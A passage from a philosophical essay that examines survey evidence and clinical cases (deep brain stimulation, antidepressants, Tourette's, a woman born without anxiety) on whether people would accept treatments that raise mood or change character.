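The people keenest on the drug were the least satisfied with their lives. This is one more reason not to treat a comfortable person's refusal as advice for an unhappy one. But the drug also appealed to happy people. Easton reports that 8 per cent of the sample, or about 80 people, called themselves fairly or very unhappy. Even if all of them were among the 262 people who said yes, about 180 of the 262 would still have been fairly or very happy.

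About twice as many people, 53 per cent, accepted Hindriks and Douven's experience pill. Disapproval of drugs may account for some of the difference, but people don't object to every drug that improves a healthy person. In an undated YouGov poll, 64 per cent of panellists said they would take a medicine to make them smarter, and 65 per cent would take one to make them faster or stronger. Only 26 per cent would try illegal recreational drugs, even without harmful side effects. The wording may matter too, since "medicine" sounds more respectable than "drug".

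In the same BBC poll, 81 per cent of respondents wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness and only 13 per cent for the greatest wealth, so it is unlikely that many were against happiness itself. Almost half named relationships as the biggest source of their own happiness, and they may have doubted that a drug could give them the same kind.

### Philosophers and ordinary trade-offs

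About 77 per cent of the professional philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. David Bourget and David Chalmers describe the survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Weijers's first-year students had given much the same answer to Nozick's original story. The philosophers were asked only whether they would enter, so the results do not separate prudential reasons for refusing from moral ones.

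The economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, gave people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One pair compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and left time for six. The two answers matched more than four times in five. When they differed, people were often giving up some happiness for money, a sense of purpose, control over their lives or the good of their families.

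These exceptions count against psychological hedonism, the claim about motives, but not against hedonism about well-being.

In *Would you choose to be happy?* (2017), Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between whole lives, one high in happiness and the other high in something else, such as income, education or career success. People mostly chose the happier life, but many preferred good health when that was the alternative. They may have found it hard to believe that a sick person could be so happy. None of these lives involved a simulation or a drug. If most people would give up a successful career to be happy, then those who refuse the BBC's drug or Nozick's machine probably do care about happiness but dislike something about how they would get it.

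People don't seem to be very attached to their present characters, either. Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts (2014), in *Goals to change personality traits*, found that most people wanted to change their personalities, and many wanted to become less prone to distress. This may be consistent with the reluctance to take drugs for mood that Riis and colleagues found, because a person may want to become calmer by her own efforts, or gradually, or only a little. Someone who would like her worry to fall from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale might be alarmed by an offer of 0. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that Ruth would have to be unusually unhappy with herself to consider the pill.

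### Stephen Fry's button

The British actor and writer Stephen Fry, who has bipolar disorder, made a BBC documentary about it in 2006. He asked other people with the condition whether they would press a button that took away "every aspect" of it (quoted in The Neurocritic's *Magic Buttons, Silver Linings, and Two-Edged Swords*, 2012). According to Addelman's *New study sheds light on Stephen Fry's portrayal of manic depression* (2018), Fry said that most of them would not. Lobban, Taylor and colleagues report in *Bipolar Disorder is a Two-Edged Sword* that nobody said yes. They also call Fry's interviewees a "highly biased sample of high-achievers and celebrities". That is hard to dispute, since someone who has built a successful career with the disorder has a lot to lose if the disorder helped.

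Siri Folstad and Warren Mansell, psychologists at the University of Manchester, put a similar question to 103 people with bipolar disorder in an online survey. Addelman says in the university's account of the study that 77 would remove the disorder permanently and 26 would keep it. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 studies, gives 75 instead of 77, perhaps because two people gave no clear answer. If the 103 were a random sample, the formula used earlier for De Brigard's students would put the share of people with bipolar disorder who would keep it between about 18 and 34 per cent.

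| Who answered | Who would remove the disorder |
|---|---|
| Fry's interviewees | A minority or nobody, depending on the account |
| 3,330 adults in a 2008 survey by a bipolar foundation | 54 per cent "definitely" |
| Folstad and Mansell's 103 participants | About 73 to 75 per cent |

Lobban and colleagues describe the 2008 survey as slightly more representative than Fry's group, though its participants also chose to take part. The survey may not conflict with the Manchester result, because some of the other 46 per cent might have pressed the button with less certainty. Either way, Fry's film is misleading about what people with the disorder usually want.

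Folstad and Mansell also offered a reversible button, which would let people switch the disorder on and off. Only 49 people seem to have wanted it, even though anyone who wanted to be rid of the disorder could have switched it off and left it off. (Luksaite and colleagues describe these 49 as people who would remove the disorder only if the effect was reversible. But 75 people accepted the permanent button, and there were only 103 respondents, so some must have accepted both.) At least 26 people therefore accepted the permanent button but not the reversible one. They may have expected to switch the disorder back on during a dull month and regret it. Ruth would have the same reason for asking her sister to lock up the pills.

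### Living it again, or losing it now

Parker, Paterson and colleagues (2012) named their study, *The 'magic button question' for those with a mood disorder*, after the question of whether people would press a button to live their lives again without the disorder. As The Neurocritic points out, they never asked this. They gave patients of a specialist clinic in Sydney questionnaires about the best and worst aspects of having a mood disorder, and whether having one "can have advantages". A patient could agree that a mood disorder can have advantages and still press the button.

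Of about 885 patients, 335 replied. Among the 111 with bipolar disorder, 62 per cent saw advantages. Among the 224 with unipolar depression, which has no highs, only 22 per cent did. The Neurocritic lists the advantages that patients named most often:

| Advantage | Patients with bipolar disorder | Patients with depression only |
|---|---|---|
| More empathy | 18% | 14% |
| More self-awareness | 12% | 9% |
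| More creativity | 14% | 1% |
| More productivity | 8% | 0% |

If a patient could live her life again without the disorder, she might lose a husband she met in hospital, a career she chose because of her illness, and whatever she learned from being ill. Removing the disorder today would leave all of that in place. Empathy and self-awareness are therefore good reasons for not wanting to have lived a different life, but much weaker reasons for staying ill. A woman who has been depressed for ten years will probably still understand depressed people after she recovers.

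Creativity and productivity are different, at least for patients who think they depend on the highs, because those patients would expect to lose them along with the disorder. Hardly anyone with depression alone mentioned either, so this group gave few reasons for refusing a button that would end their depression today. They resemble Ruth more than the bipolar patients do, because her anxiety has no highs. But none of these button surveys asked people with depression or anxiety alone whether they would press it.

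The same distinction applies to a much-quoted remark by the American psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who has bipolar disorder. Lobban and colleagues begin their paper with her statement that she thinks she would choose to have it. In her memoir, *An Unquiet Mind*, she adds that she would not choose it if lithium did not work for her. She was choosing life with a treated illness, and doing so in retrospect.

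For *On being and having*, Ponticiello, Chang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 adults whose bipolar disorder was stable. One woman said she would turn down a magic wand that would remove it that day, because it had "made me who I am today". But the wand would not change her past, so her answer is a reason to refuse only if she also believes that her character still depends on the disorder. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from the disorder having helped to form her. Ruth could similarly be glad that anxiety led her to inspect bridges and still ask whether she needs to be anxious to keep inspecting them.

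### The highs and the self

Addelman writes that a quarter of the Manchester participants would keep their disorder because they value its creative highs. In the same article, Mansell says they see it as part of their makeup, and that they would have high moods without the disorder if they could find a way.

If Mansell is right about that, many of them mainly want to keep the highs. Someone who wants to keep the disorder because it is part of her would not be satisfied by the same elation from another source. A person who wants the highs for pleasure might even accept Ruth's pill, if it made her happy enough.

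Patients can want the highs and still want the disorder gone. Luksaite and colleagues describe a relapse-prevention therapy group in which only one person out of ten wanted to stop mania. This can be consistent with the Manchester result. Suppose a woman has 4 weeks of mania a year, each worth 8 points to her, and 12 weeks of depression, each worth −7. Mania adds 32 points to her year and depression takes away 84. She would refuse a button that removed only the mania, but press one that removed both. The example rates mania generously, since mania can also bring debts, affairs and divorce. One of the people Ponticiello and colleagues interviewed compared mania to a good drug with "a really bad comedown".

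Some patients value the lows as well. Lobban and colleagues interviewed ten people with bipolar disorder about its positive side, and many thought themselves lucky to have a wider range of feeling than other people. One man, who had conducted funerals for children, believed that his own dark periods helped him understand the parents' suffering. Four of the ten described serious suicide attempts, so they knew how severe depression can be. Patients who value the lows would lose something even if a button removed only their depression. They might also dislike Pearce's plan to raise everyone's mood if it narrowed their range of feeling.

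Participants also differed in how they thought about the disorder and the self. Some could not separate the two. A woman the paper calls Christina said that her high and low selves were "completely different people". Only one participant, Luke, described the illness as separate from himself, and he said that when he became ill, "you lose yourself". If he sees the disorder this way, wanting to be himself is a reason to press the button.

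In Folstad and Mansell's survey, people who saw the disorder as part of their identity were less likely to want to be rid of it. The arguments from narrative identity would predict this, but there are other explanations. People with milder symptoms may find it easier both to accept the disorder as their own and to live with it. The participants also explained their choices in their own words, and someone who has just decided to keep a disorder may call it part of herself to justify the decision. To find out whether people identify with the disorder before they decide to keep it, researchers would need to ask them how they see it, then offer them the button some time later.

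What patients say about the highs also depends on how researchers ask. Only 14 per cent of Parker's bipolar patients mentioned creativity when they had to think of advantages themselves. Another Australian study, reviewed by Luksaite and colleagues, asked 219 patients directly about creative periods, and 82 per cent said they had been creative when manic or hypomanic. Many patients probably think they are more creative during a high but don't see this as one of the main advantages of being ill. Neither figure shows whether they produced better work.

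### Who answers, and in what mood

The 38 per cent response rate leaves a lot of room for error in Parker's results. About 119 of the 335 patients who replied saw advantages in their disorder. The share in the whole group could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of the other 550 did, to 76 per cent, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but patients with something good to report may have been more willing to fill in the forms, and very ill patients less able to.

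The mix of diagnoses matters as well. Of the 111 bipolar patients, 92 had bipolar II, in which the highs are hypomanic, and only 19 had bipolar I, which involves full mania. The Neurocritic notes that bipolar I is actually the commoner of the two in New Zealand, at 1.0 per cent of people against 0.7 per cent. Parker and colleagues reported that patients with bipolar II were three times as likely to see advantages. If so, the shares must have been about 70 per cent for bipolar II and 23 per cent for bipolar I to give 62 per cent overall. With New Zealand's mix of patients, the overall figure would be

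(1.0 × 23 + 0.7 × 70) ÷ 1.7 ≈ 42 per cent.

This correction is rough because The Neurocritic could not make sense of the numbers behind the threefold difference. Luksaite and colleagues add that some of the patients had "soft bipolar" and did not meet the full criteria for bipolar disorder.

Lobban and colleagues argue that studies that recruit patients through clinics make the disorder look bleaker than it is, because people who stay in touch with mental health services tend to be those doing worst. They found their own participants mainly through voluntary groups and advertised a study of the disorder's positive aspects, which probably attracted people with good things to say about it. Ponticiello and colleagues looked for people with steady work or study and a stable home, and two of the researchers were also participants. These interviews help explain why someone might keep the disorder,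 but they can't be used to estimate how many people would.

A person's mood when she answers could change her answer completely. Someone in the middle of a high may see nothing to cure, but two months later she might press any button offered to her. Lobban and colleagues left out two interviews because the speakers were hypomanic at the time. Luksaite and colleagues report that Parker's patients were just as likely to name advantages in one mood as in another. Their review gives a test statistic of 2.7 and a *p* of 0.97, which are consistent only if the test compared about ten moods. If it compared just two, such as depressed and not depressed, *p* would be about 0.10, and a real effect of mood would be quite possible.

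Even a perfect sample would not show whether people are right to keep their disorder. Some may be influenced by status quo bias, and some may not remember how bad their last depression was. But they have experienced both the highs and the lows, unlike most people who refuse Nozick's machine.

### Cures for lifelong conditions

Some disabled people would also refuse a cure. Harlan Hahn and Todd Belt (2004) surveyed American activists for *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists*. Those who affirmed their disability as part of who they were, and those who had been disabled from an early age, were more likely to say they would refuse a cure. Activists are an unusual group, since many have made friends and found a purpose through disability. But the link with early disability makes sense, because someone disabled from birth has no earlier life to go back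 to.

Like the activists who had been disabled from childhood, Ruth can't remember a time before her condition. But a woman who uses a wheelchair may find that stairs and other people's attitudes cause most of her difficulties. Anxiety is unpleasant in itself, and Ruth would still lie awake even if everyone around her were considerate.

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is another condition that people often have from childhood. *Comparison of the burden of illness for adults with ADHD across seven countries* reports what adults with ADHD said in focus groups and interviews about an instant cure. Thirty would take it, 38 would not, 17 were ambivalent and 23 did not answer. Among those who answered, 45 per cent would refuse, compared with about a quarter of the people with bipolar disorder in Manchester. Many described ADHD as an important part of their personality, with good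 and bad sides. They were speaking in front of an interviewer, and often other people with ADHD, which may have made it harder to say they wanted to be rid of it.

One Canadian participant thought a magic wand might be good for children, who could then develop normally, but found it hard to say what it would do for an adult who was already "a result of all this". By the same reasoning, Ruth could turn down the pill for herself and still want it for an anxious eight-year-old niece.

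## Clinical cases: people whose mood or character was changed by treatment

The choices in those surveys and interviews were hypothetical. A few people have faced something closer to the real choice, because doctors gave them electrodes or drugs that lifted their mood or changed their temperament. Nearly all were severely ill, and most could stop the treatment if they disliked it, so none faced quite the same choice as Ruth. But unlike people answering a questionnaire, they had to live with the results.

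### Patients with a button of their own

From the 1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath and his group at Tulane University in New Orleans put electrodes into patients' brains. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment the group published in 1963, which followed the same plan as the animal research Olds and Milner had started. A man of 35 had electrodes in eight parts of his brain, including the septal area. The researchers labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button that each sent current to one electrode, and kept changing which electrodes these controls were connected to and how strong the current was.

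In 1972 Heath described a 24-year-old man, called B-19 in the reports, who pressed a button to stimulate his brain more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath wrote that the man was euphoric. Another patient said he pressed so often because he felt as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came. A third pressed most often for a current he didn't enjoy. He said it seemed to bring him to the edge of remembering something, and he became irritable because he never quite remembered it.

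The experiments were ethically indefensible. Many of the patients depended on Heath for their care, so it is doubtful that they agreed freely. B-19 was gay, and Heath stimulated his reward system in an attempt to make him heterosexual. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* alleges that the sex involved was forced and that the treatment led to the patient's suicide. The claim about suicide needs better support, because the article makes it only in passing and also calls Heath a Texan, although he worked in Louisiana. Heath's reports are also weak evidence about pleasure, since the patients had reasons to please him and most of what we know about their feelings comes from him.

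A later case is more informative, because the patient could use her stimulator at home. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a part that relays sensations from the body. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, but she soon found that the current also aroused her sexually. According to details quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the current continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, though these did not bring her to orgasm.

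Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the woman's next two years. She spent whole days stimulating herself, neglected her hygiene and lost interest in her husband and children. She adjusted the current so often that she developed a sore on her finger. The stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times, but she carried on. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device away from her, but soon demanded it back each time. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

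### Wanting and liking

Like Olds's rats, someone who presses a button all day must want what it gives her, but she may not enjoy it. The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, which is the pleasure a reward gives, from wanting, which makes an animal go after it. The two usually occur together. To measure liking separately, Berridge needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work, so he used rats' facial expressions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does.

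Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system, will starve with food in front of them. But when Berridge and his colleagues put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual, so they apparently still liked it. Berridge also found that rats can want food more without liking it more. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make a rat eat greedily, but during stimulation the rats did not lick their lips more than before, and if anything they gaped more, which is a sign of dislike.

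A count of button presses therefore measures wanting. Portenoy's patient did find the current pleasant, at least at first, but she later had frequent attacks of anxiety and begged her relatives to make her stop, which suggests she wasn't simply enjoying herself. The man who pressed because he could almost remember something may have felt hardly any pleasure.

These cases are a good reason to fear real electrodes, but they don't count against hedonism. If the stimulation mainly made the woman want more of it, a hedonist would have told her to get rid of the stimulator. Her case would be a problem for hedonism only if she had felt lasting bliss while neglecting her family.

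She also resembles the addict who wishes he didn't want his drug. When she asked her family to take the stimulator, she was trying to protect what she cared about from a desire she knew would return.

### Three volts or four

Deep brain stimulation is now an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, and a remote control can adjust the current or turn it off, as *Losing Meaning* explains. Doctors also use it experimentally for depression and other psychiatric conditions.

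"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and generalised anxiety. A few years earlier, surgeons had put electrodes into his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and the stimulation had worked fairly well. According to Nautilus, he then went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, and Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each setting, the patient rated his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

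| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the battery last longer. The next day, just before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn it up. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the weeks to come.

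Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to go up and down so that they can enjoy good events. The patient gave in and went home with the setting at 3 volts. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors never found out what became of him. Frank wonders whether he found a doctor who would agree to his request.

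He asked at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal and he had had a night to think, so we can't dismiss his request as a product of euphoria, as we could if he had made it at 4 volts. He had also tried both settings. But he had tried 4 volts only briefly, and the memory of it might have left him wanting more of something he would not have kept enjoying.

Synofzik's argument about mood is a strong one against setting the stimulator to 4 volts. A man whose well-being is already 10 out of 10 can't feel any better when his daughter is born. But the patient had asked to be only a little happier, and at 7 out of 10, good news could still have lifted his mood. The sharp changes in his ratings are a better reason for caution. One extra volt took him from normal to ecstatic, and a second brought most of his anxiety back. Stimulation can also trigger mania, so a small mistake might have done him serious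 harm.

Synofzik and his colleagues wrote that doctors need not go beyond the usual therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and that patients don't decide how to set a heart pacemaker. Frank replied that few people understand heartbeats, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. He is right that the patient is the expert on how he feels, but the patient may know less about how he behaves when he feels that way.

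The three doctors saw nothing necessarily wrong with using stimulation to make people happier, but they objected that it was expensive and that nobody had shown it would benefit those people. The system costs about $20,000, and surgery and hospital care add another $50,000 to $100,000. These are good reasons for a doctor or an insurer to refuse. But they don't show that the patient would have been worse off at a slightly higher setting, and he probably cared about that more than anyone else did.

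### From minus ten to zero

The American neurologist Helen Mayberg told Frank that it is not her job to make people happy. She says she brings depressed patients "from minus 10 to 0" and leaves the rest to them. She targets area 25, a small region near the base of the brain that is overactive in depression and also becomes active when healthy people think of something sad.

Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on their first patient, a former nurse, in Toronto in May 2003. They told her to report anything she noticed. Current at the lowest contact on the electrode did nothing, even at 9 volts. When they moved to a contact half a millimetre higher, at 6 volts, she suddenly asked whether they were doing something to her. She said she felt a great calm, like going outside after a long winter and seeing the first shoots. The feeling disappeared as soon as they switched off the current.

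The lasting improvement in Mayberg's patients came gradually over months, and involved no euphoria. One woman with a history of drinking went home and waited to feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that there was nothing to wait for. (The treatment may be less effective than these stories suggest. In a later and larger trial, patients receiving stimulation did not do significantly better over six months than patients whose implants were switched off.)

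Thomas Schlaepfer, Synofzik's co-author, thinks the central problem in depression is an inability to feel pleasure, so he stimulates the reward system. Mayberg predicts that this will lead patients to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer answers that none of his patients stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, a reward pathway, has become hypomanic. At worst, too much current makes them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. Portenoy's patient gives Mayberg's fear some support, but her electrode was in a different place.

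If Mayberg is right that doctors can remove distress without adding pleasure, Ruth could refuse everything that resembles wireheading and still accept relief. She would then have to fill her evenings with something other than worry. Mayberg's patients find this hard, as did the woman who waited for euphoria.

### Estranged or restored

Some patients whose symptoms improve feel that they have become someone else. *Losing Meaning* mentions reports of alienation, impulsiveness, loss of vitality, changes of libido, and "feeling like a robot". *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes interviews by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who found that people with Parkinson's disease can experience such a change as a loss or a recovery. They call the first deteriorative estrangement, in which patients feel that their self has declined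 and that they are powerless, and the second restorative estrangement, in which patients feel that they have regained something central to who they were before the illness. Which one a patient feels seems to be related to how she saw herself and her illness before the operation.

*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports the second kind of change in people with depression, based on interviews with six patients and five carers before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before they became ill, though still far from the person they wanted to be. Their relationships mostly improved too, but this was difficult because both sides had to get used to new roles. Ruth's sister, for example, might enjoy the silence but not know what to do when Ruth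 stopped needing her.

This is encouraging for people who remember being well. But Ruth has no calm earlier self to return to, so the patients who felt restored can't tell her what the pill would be like for her.

Researchers disagree about how often patients feel estranged and whether the stimulation causes it. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of OCD patients, reviews the earlier evidence, which is limited. Two of four interview studies of people with Parkinson's disease or dystonia, another movement disorder, mention no personality changes. The other two only briefly discuss how a changed body may affect a patient's identity. The only evidence on psychiatric patients was a few case reports.

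Small studies can easily miss the problem. If one patient in ten felt estranged, a study of six patients would include no such person about half the time, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Case reports overrepresent the problem, because a doctor is more likely to write up a patient who feels like a robot than one who feels much as before. A 2025 review, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that candidates for the operation often worry about unwanted changes, and that scholars still don't agree on a definition of personality. Without a shared definition, their estimates will be hard to compare.

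Patients may also fail to notice a change. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after it. Patients scored higher on impulsivity and lower on persistence after surgery. Their close relatives also thought they had become worse at considering consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this.

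The relatives may well be right, since someone who no longer stops to think would have trouble noticing the change. But they may also have been looking for changes after brain surgery. Doctors often reduce a patient's Parkinson's drugs after the operation, and those drugs can affect impulsiveness, so the electrode may not be the only cause. If Ruth takes her pill, she would be wise to ask a colleague to check her bridges for a while, even if she feels as careful as ever.

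### Asking with the current off

Synofzik's patient could compare two settings, while a patient who can switch the stimulator off can compare life with and without the treatment. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, discuss patients who make different choices about their care depending on whether the stimulator is on. Psychosurgery and psychiatric drugs can also influence a patient's decisions about treatment. But stimulation is reversible, and Meier and D'Sa propose using that reversibility to strengthen patients' autonomy.

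A 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease faced an extreme version of this choice. When his stimulator was on, he could move well but was manic, and his doctors could not control the mania with drugs or by adjusting the current. Without stimulation, he was mentally well but bedridden. The doctors switched the stimulator off and asked him whether he would rather live in a nursing home without stimulation or in a psychiatric hospital with it, and he chose the hospital.

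He chose this in his right mind, knowing that the treatment would change him. His case shows that someone judging by his present values can accept a drastic change of character if the benefit is large enough. But being able to move was a very large benefit, and he could also expect his doctors to ask him again.

A patient isn't always a better judge of her treatment with the current off, since depression can itself make treatment seem pointless. If her answer changes when the current is switched off, her doctors still have to decide which answer to trust. But because the treatment is reversible, she can try it without committing herself, which the identity-changing pill would not allow. After taking that pill, Ruth could judge it only as the person it had made her, and a changed person's approval is weak evidence that the change was good.

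### Tics at the weekend

The effects of drugs can be reversible too. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Ray, a patient with Tourette's syndrome, in *Witty Ticcy Ray* (London Review of Books, 1981). Ray was 24 when they met and had had violent tics since he was four. The tics came every few seconds, and he had lost a dozen jobs because of them. But he was a gifted jazz drummer who turned sudden tics into wild improvisations, and he won at ping-pong with unexpected shots.

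Sacks gave Ray an eighth of a milligram of haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine, and his tics almost vanished for two hours. He then prescribed a quarter of a milligram three times a day. A week later Ray came back with a black eye and a broken nose. He liked to dart in and out of revolving doors, and the drug had ruined his timing. Many of his tics had only slowed down, so that he got stuck halfway through them.

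Ray was also afraid of what would be left if the drug worked. "I consist of tics," he told Sacks. He said he couldn't imagine life without Tourette's and wasn't sure he would like it. They agreed to meet every week for three months to imagine such a life. When Ray tried the same dose again, it removed the tics without serious side effects, and it continued to do so for the next nine years. Sacks believed the preparation had made the difference. He may have been right, but with one patient and no comparison, we can't rule out that Ray's body reacted differently the second time for some other reason.

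In those nine years Ray became a father and held a responsible job on Wall Street. His marriage, which the tics had threatened, became stable. He evidently still had an identity without the tics. But on the drug he was also slower and less funny, and his drumming became merely competent, which was the loss that mattered most to him. So he decided to take haloperidol only during the working week, and had done so for three years when Sacks wrote about him.

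Ray's timetable suits someone with more than one thing to protect. The drug helped him in his job and, presumably, his family life, while the tics helped his music. He didn't have to decide which state was the real Ray, though he told Sacks that neither was really free. Many people with bipolar disorder in the Manchester survey had wanted a switch of this kind. Ruth might do best with the opposite timetable, anxious while she inspected bridges from Monday to Friday and calm at the weekend, if a drug could work that quickly and her sister didn't travel by train during the week.

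Ray's case also shows that a person can be wrong when he predicts that a treatment will leave nothing of him. But we should be careful about relying on Ray's words as Sacks reports them. In Nautilus, the neurologist Pria Anand discusses a report by the journalist Rachel Aviv that Sacks's private papers suggest he invented parts of his case histories and gave some patients his own thoughts. In one case history, a woman called Rebecca recovers from her grandmother's death and joins a theatre group. In Sacks's journals, she never joins one and tells him that she wishes she had never been born. Sacks called these stories "half-report, half-imagined". Anand doesn't mention Ray, and the outline of his case may be accurate, but Sacks could have exaggerated the contrast between Ray's two selves.

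### An antidepressant and the tendency to worry

Antidepressant trials include more patients, whose cases are less striking. *Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) compared 120 people with major depression who took paroxetine, a common antidepressant, with 60 who took a placebo and 60 who had cognitive therapy. It measured extraversion and neuroticism. Neuroticism, which Ruth has in abundance, is a lasting tendency to feel anxious and easily upset.

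A depressed person may describe herself as a worrier because she is depressed. Her neuroticism score would then fall as her mood improved, without any change in her personality. Tang and colleagues could test this because many patients on the placebo got better too. Psychiatric News reports that their depression fell 75 per cent as much as it did in patients on paroxetine. If neuroticism scores just followed mood, the placebo group's scores should also have fallen about three-quarters as far. They hardly changed, while the scores of the patients on paroxetine fell.

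This suggests that the drug affects neuroticism in some way other than simply lifting depression. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* offers two explanations. The drug might change personality directly and so lift depression, or it might act on something else that underlies both. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, suggests that the first explanation is incomplete. Paroxetine still lowered neuroticism more than the placebo did after the researchers adjusted for changes in psychological symptoms (*p* = 0.01). But on two of three symptom scales, the fall in neuroticism did not fully explain why symptoms improved more on the drug than on the placebo.

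Other trials make the finding less certain. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a similar drug on healthy people with depressed relatives and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. But these volunteers started with low to medium scores, so the drug had little to reduce. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, neuroticism had fallen after six weeks in depressed patients who took escitalopram (estimate 0.38), and had fallen more in those who had therapy with the psychedelic drug psilocybin (0.63). Unlike the trial by Tang and colleagues, this one had no group that received only a placebo, so it can't separate a change in personality from an improvement in mood.

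If they are right, many people already take a weak version of Ruth's pill. Nobody in the trial had to become carefree or lose interest in her work. The researchers did not ask whether the patients still felt like themselves, and a patient's questionnaire score can fall without her feeling like a stranger to herself. Robert DeRubeis suggested to Penn Today that such drugs may bring personality closer to normal. For a patient who was less anxious before she became depressed, this might feel like recovery. The patients were already ill when the trial began, so the trial can't show how many had once been less anxious and how many, like Ruth, had always worried.

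The patients who had therapy also changed, perhaps through a different mechanism, which fits DeGrazia's point that psychotherapists try to change the same traits that these drugs affect.

### Born without anxiety

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, has never needed any of these treatments. She was in her mid-sixties when doctors noticed that she wanted no painkillers after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had been getting cuts and burns all her life without feeling them. In *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) traced this to a small missing stretch of DNA and a fairly common genetic variant. Together they weaken an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis.

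The researchers found more anandamide in Cameron's blood than in the blood of people who had only the common variant. On standard questionnaires, she scored 0 out of 21 for anxiety and 0 out of 27 for depression. She told the doctors that she didn't panic even in a car accident.

Cameron's life has gone well, which shows that a person can work, marry and bring up children with almost no anxiety. But she has lacked the warnings that other people get from pain. She sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it, and her hip joint had deteriorated badly before anyone treated it. Bostrom's worry about the hand on the stove was therefore realistic, although her wounds healed unusually fast. She also often loses her keys or forgets the word she was about to say, and this forgetfulness might be a bigger drawback for a bridge inspector than being calm.

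We can't tell how much of Cameron's cheerfulness comes from anandamide. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that the DNA she is missing normally helps to keep the gene for the enzyme active, and that hundreds of other genes also behaved differently in her cells. A drug that blocks the same enzyme raised anandamide in people with arthritis but did not relieve their pain, so a pill that copied one part of Cameron's biology might do very little for Ruth.

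Cameron also can't show what it would be like to become calm at fifty. Her marriage, her work and her sense of herself all developed without anxiety, so she has never stopped worrying after other people had come to rely on it, or had to ask whether she still cared about something she no longer feared for. She didn't know she was unusual until the doctors told her.
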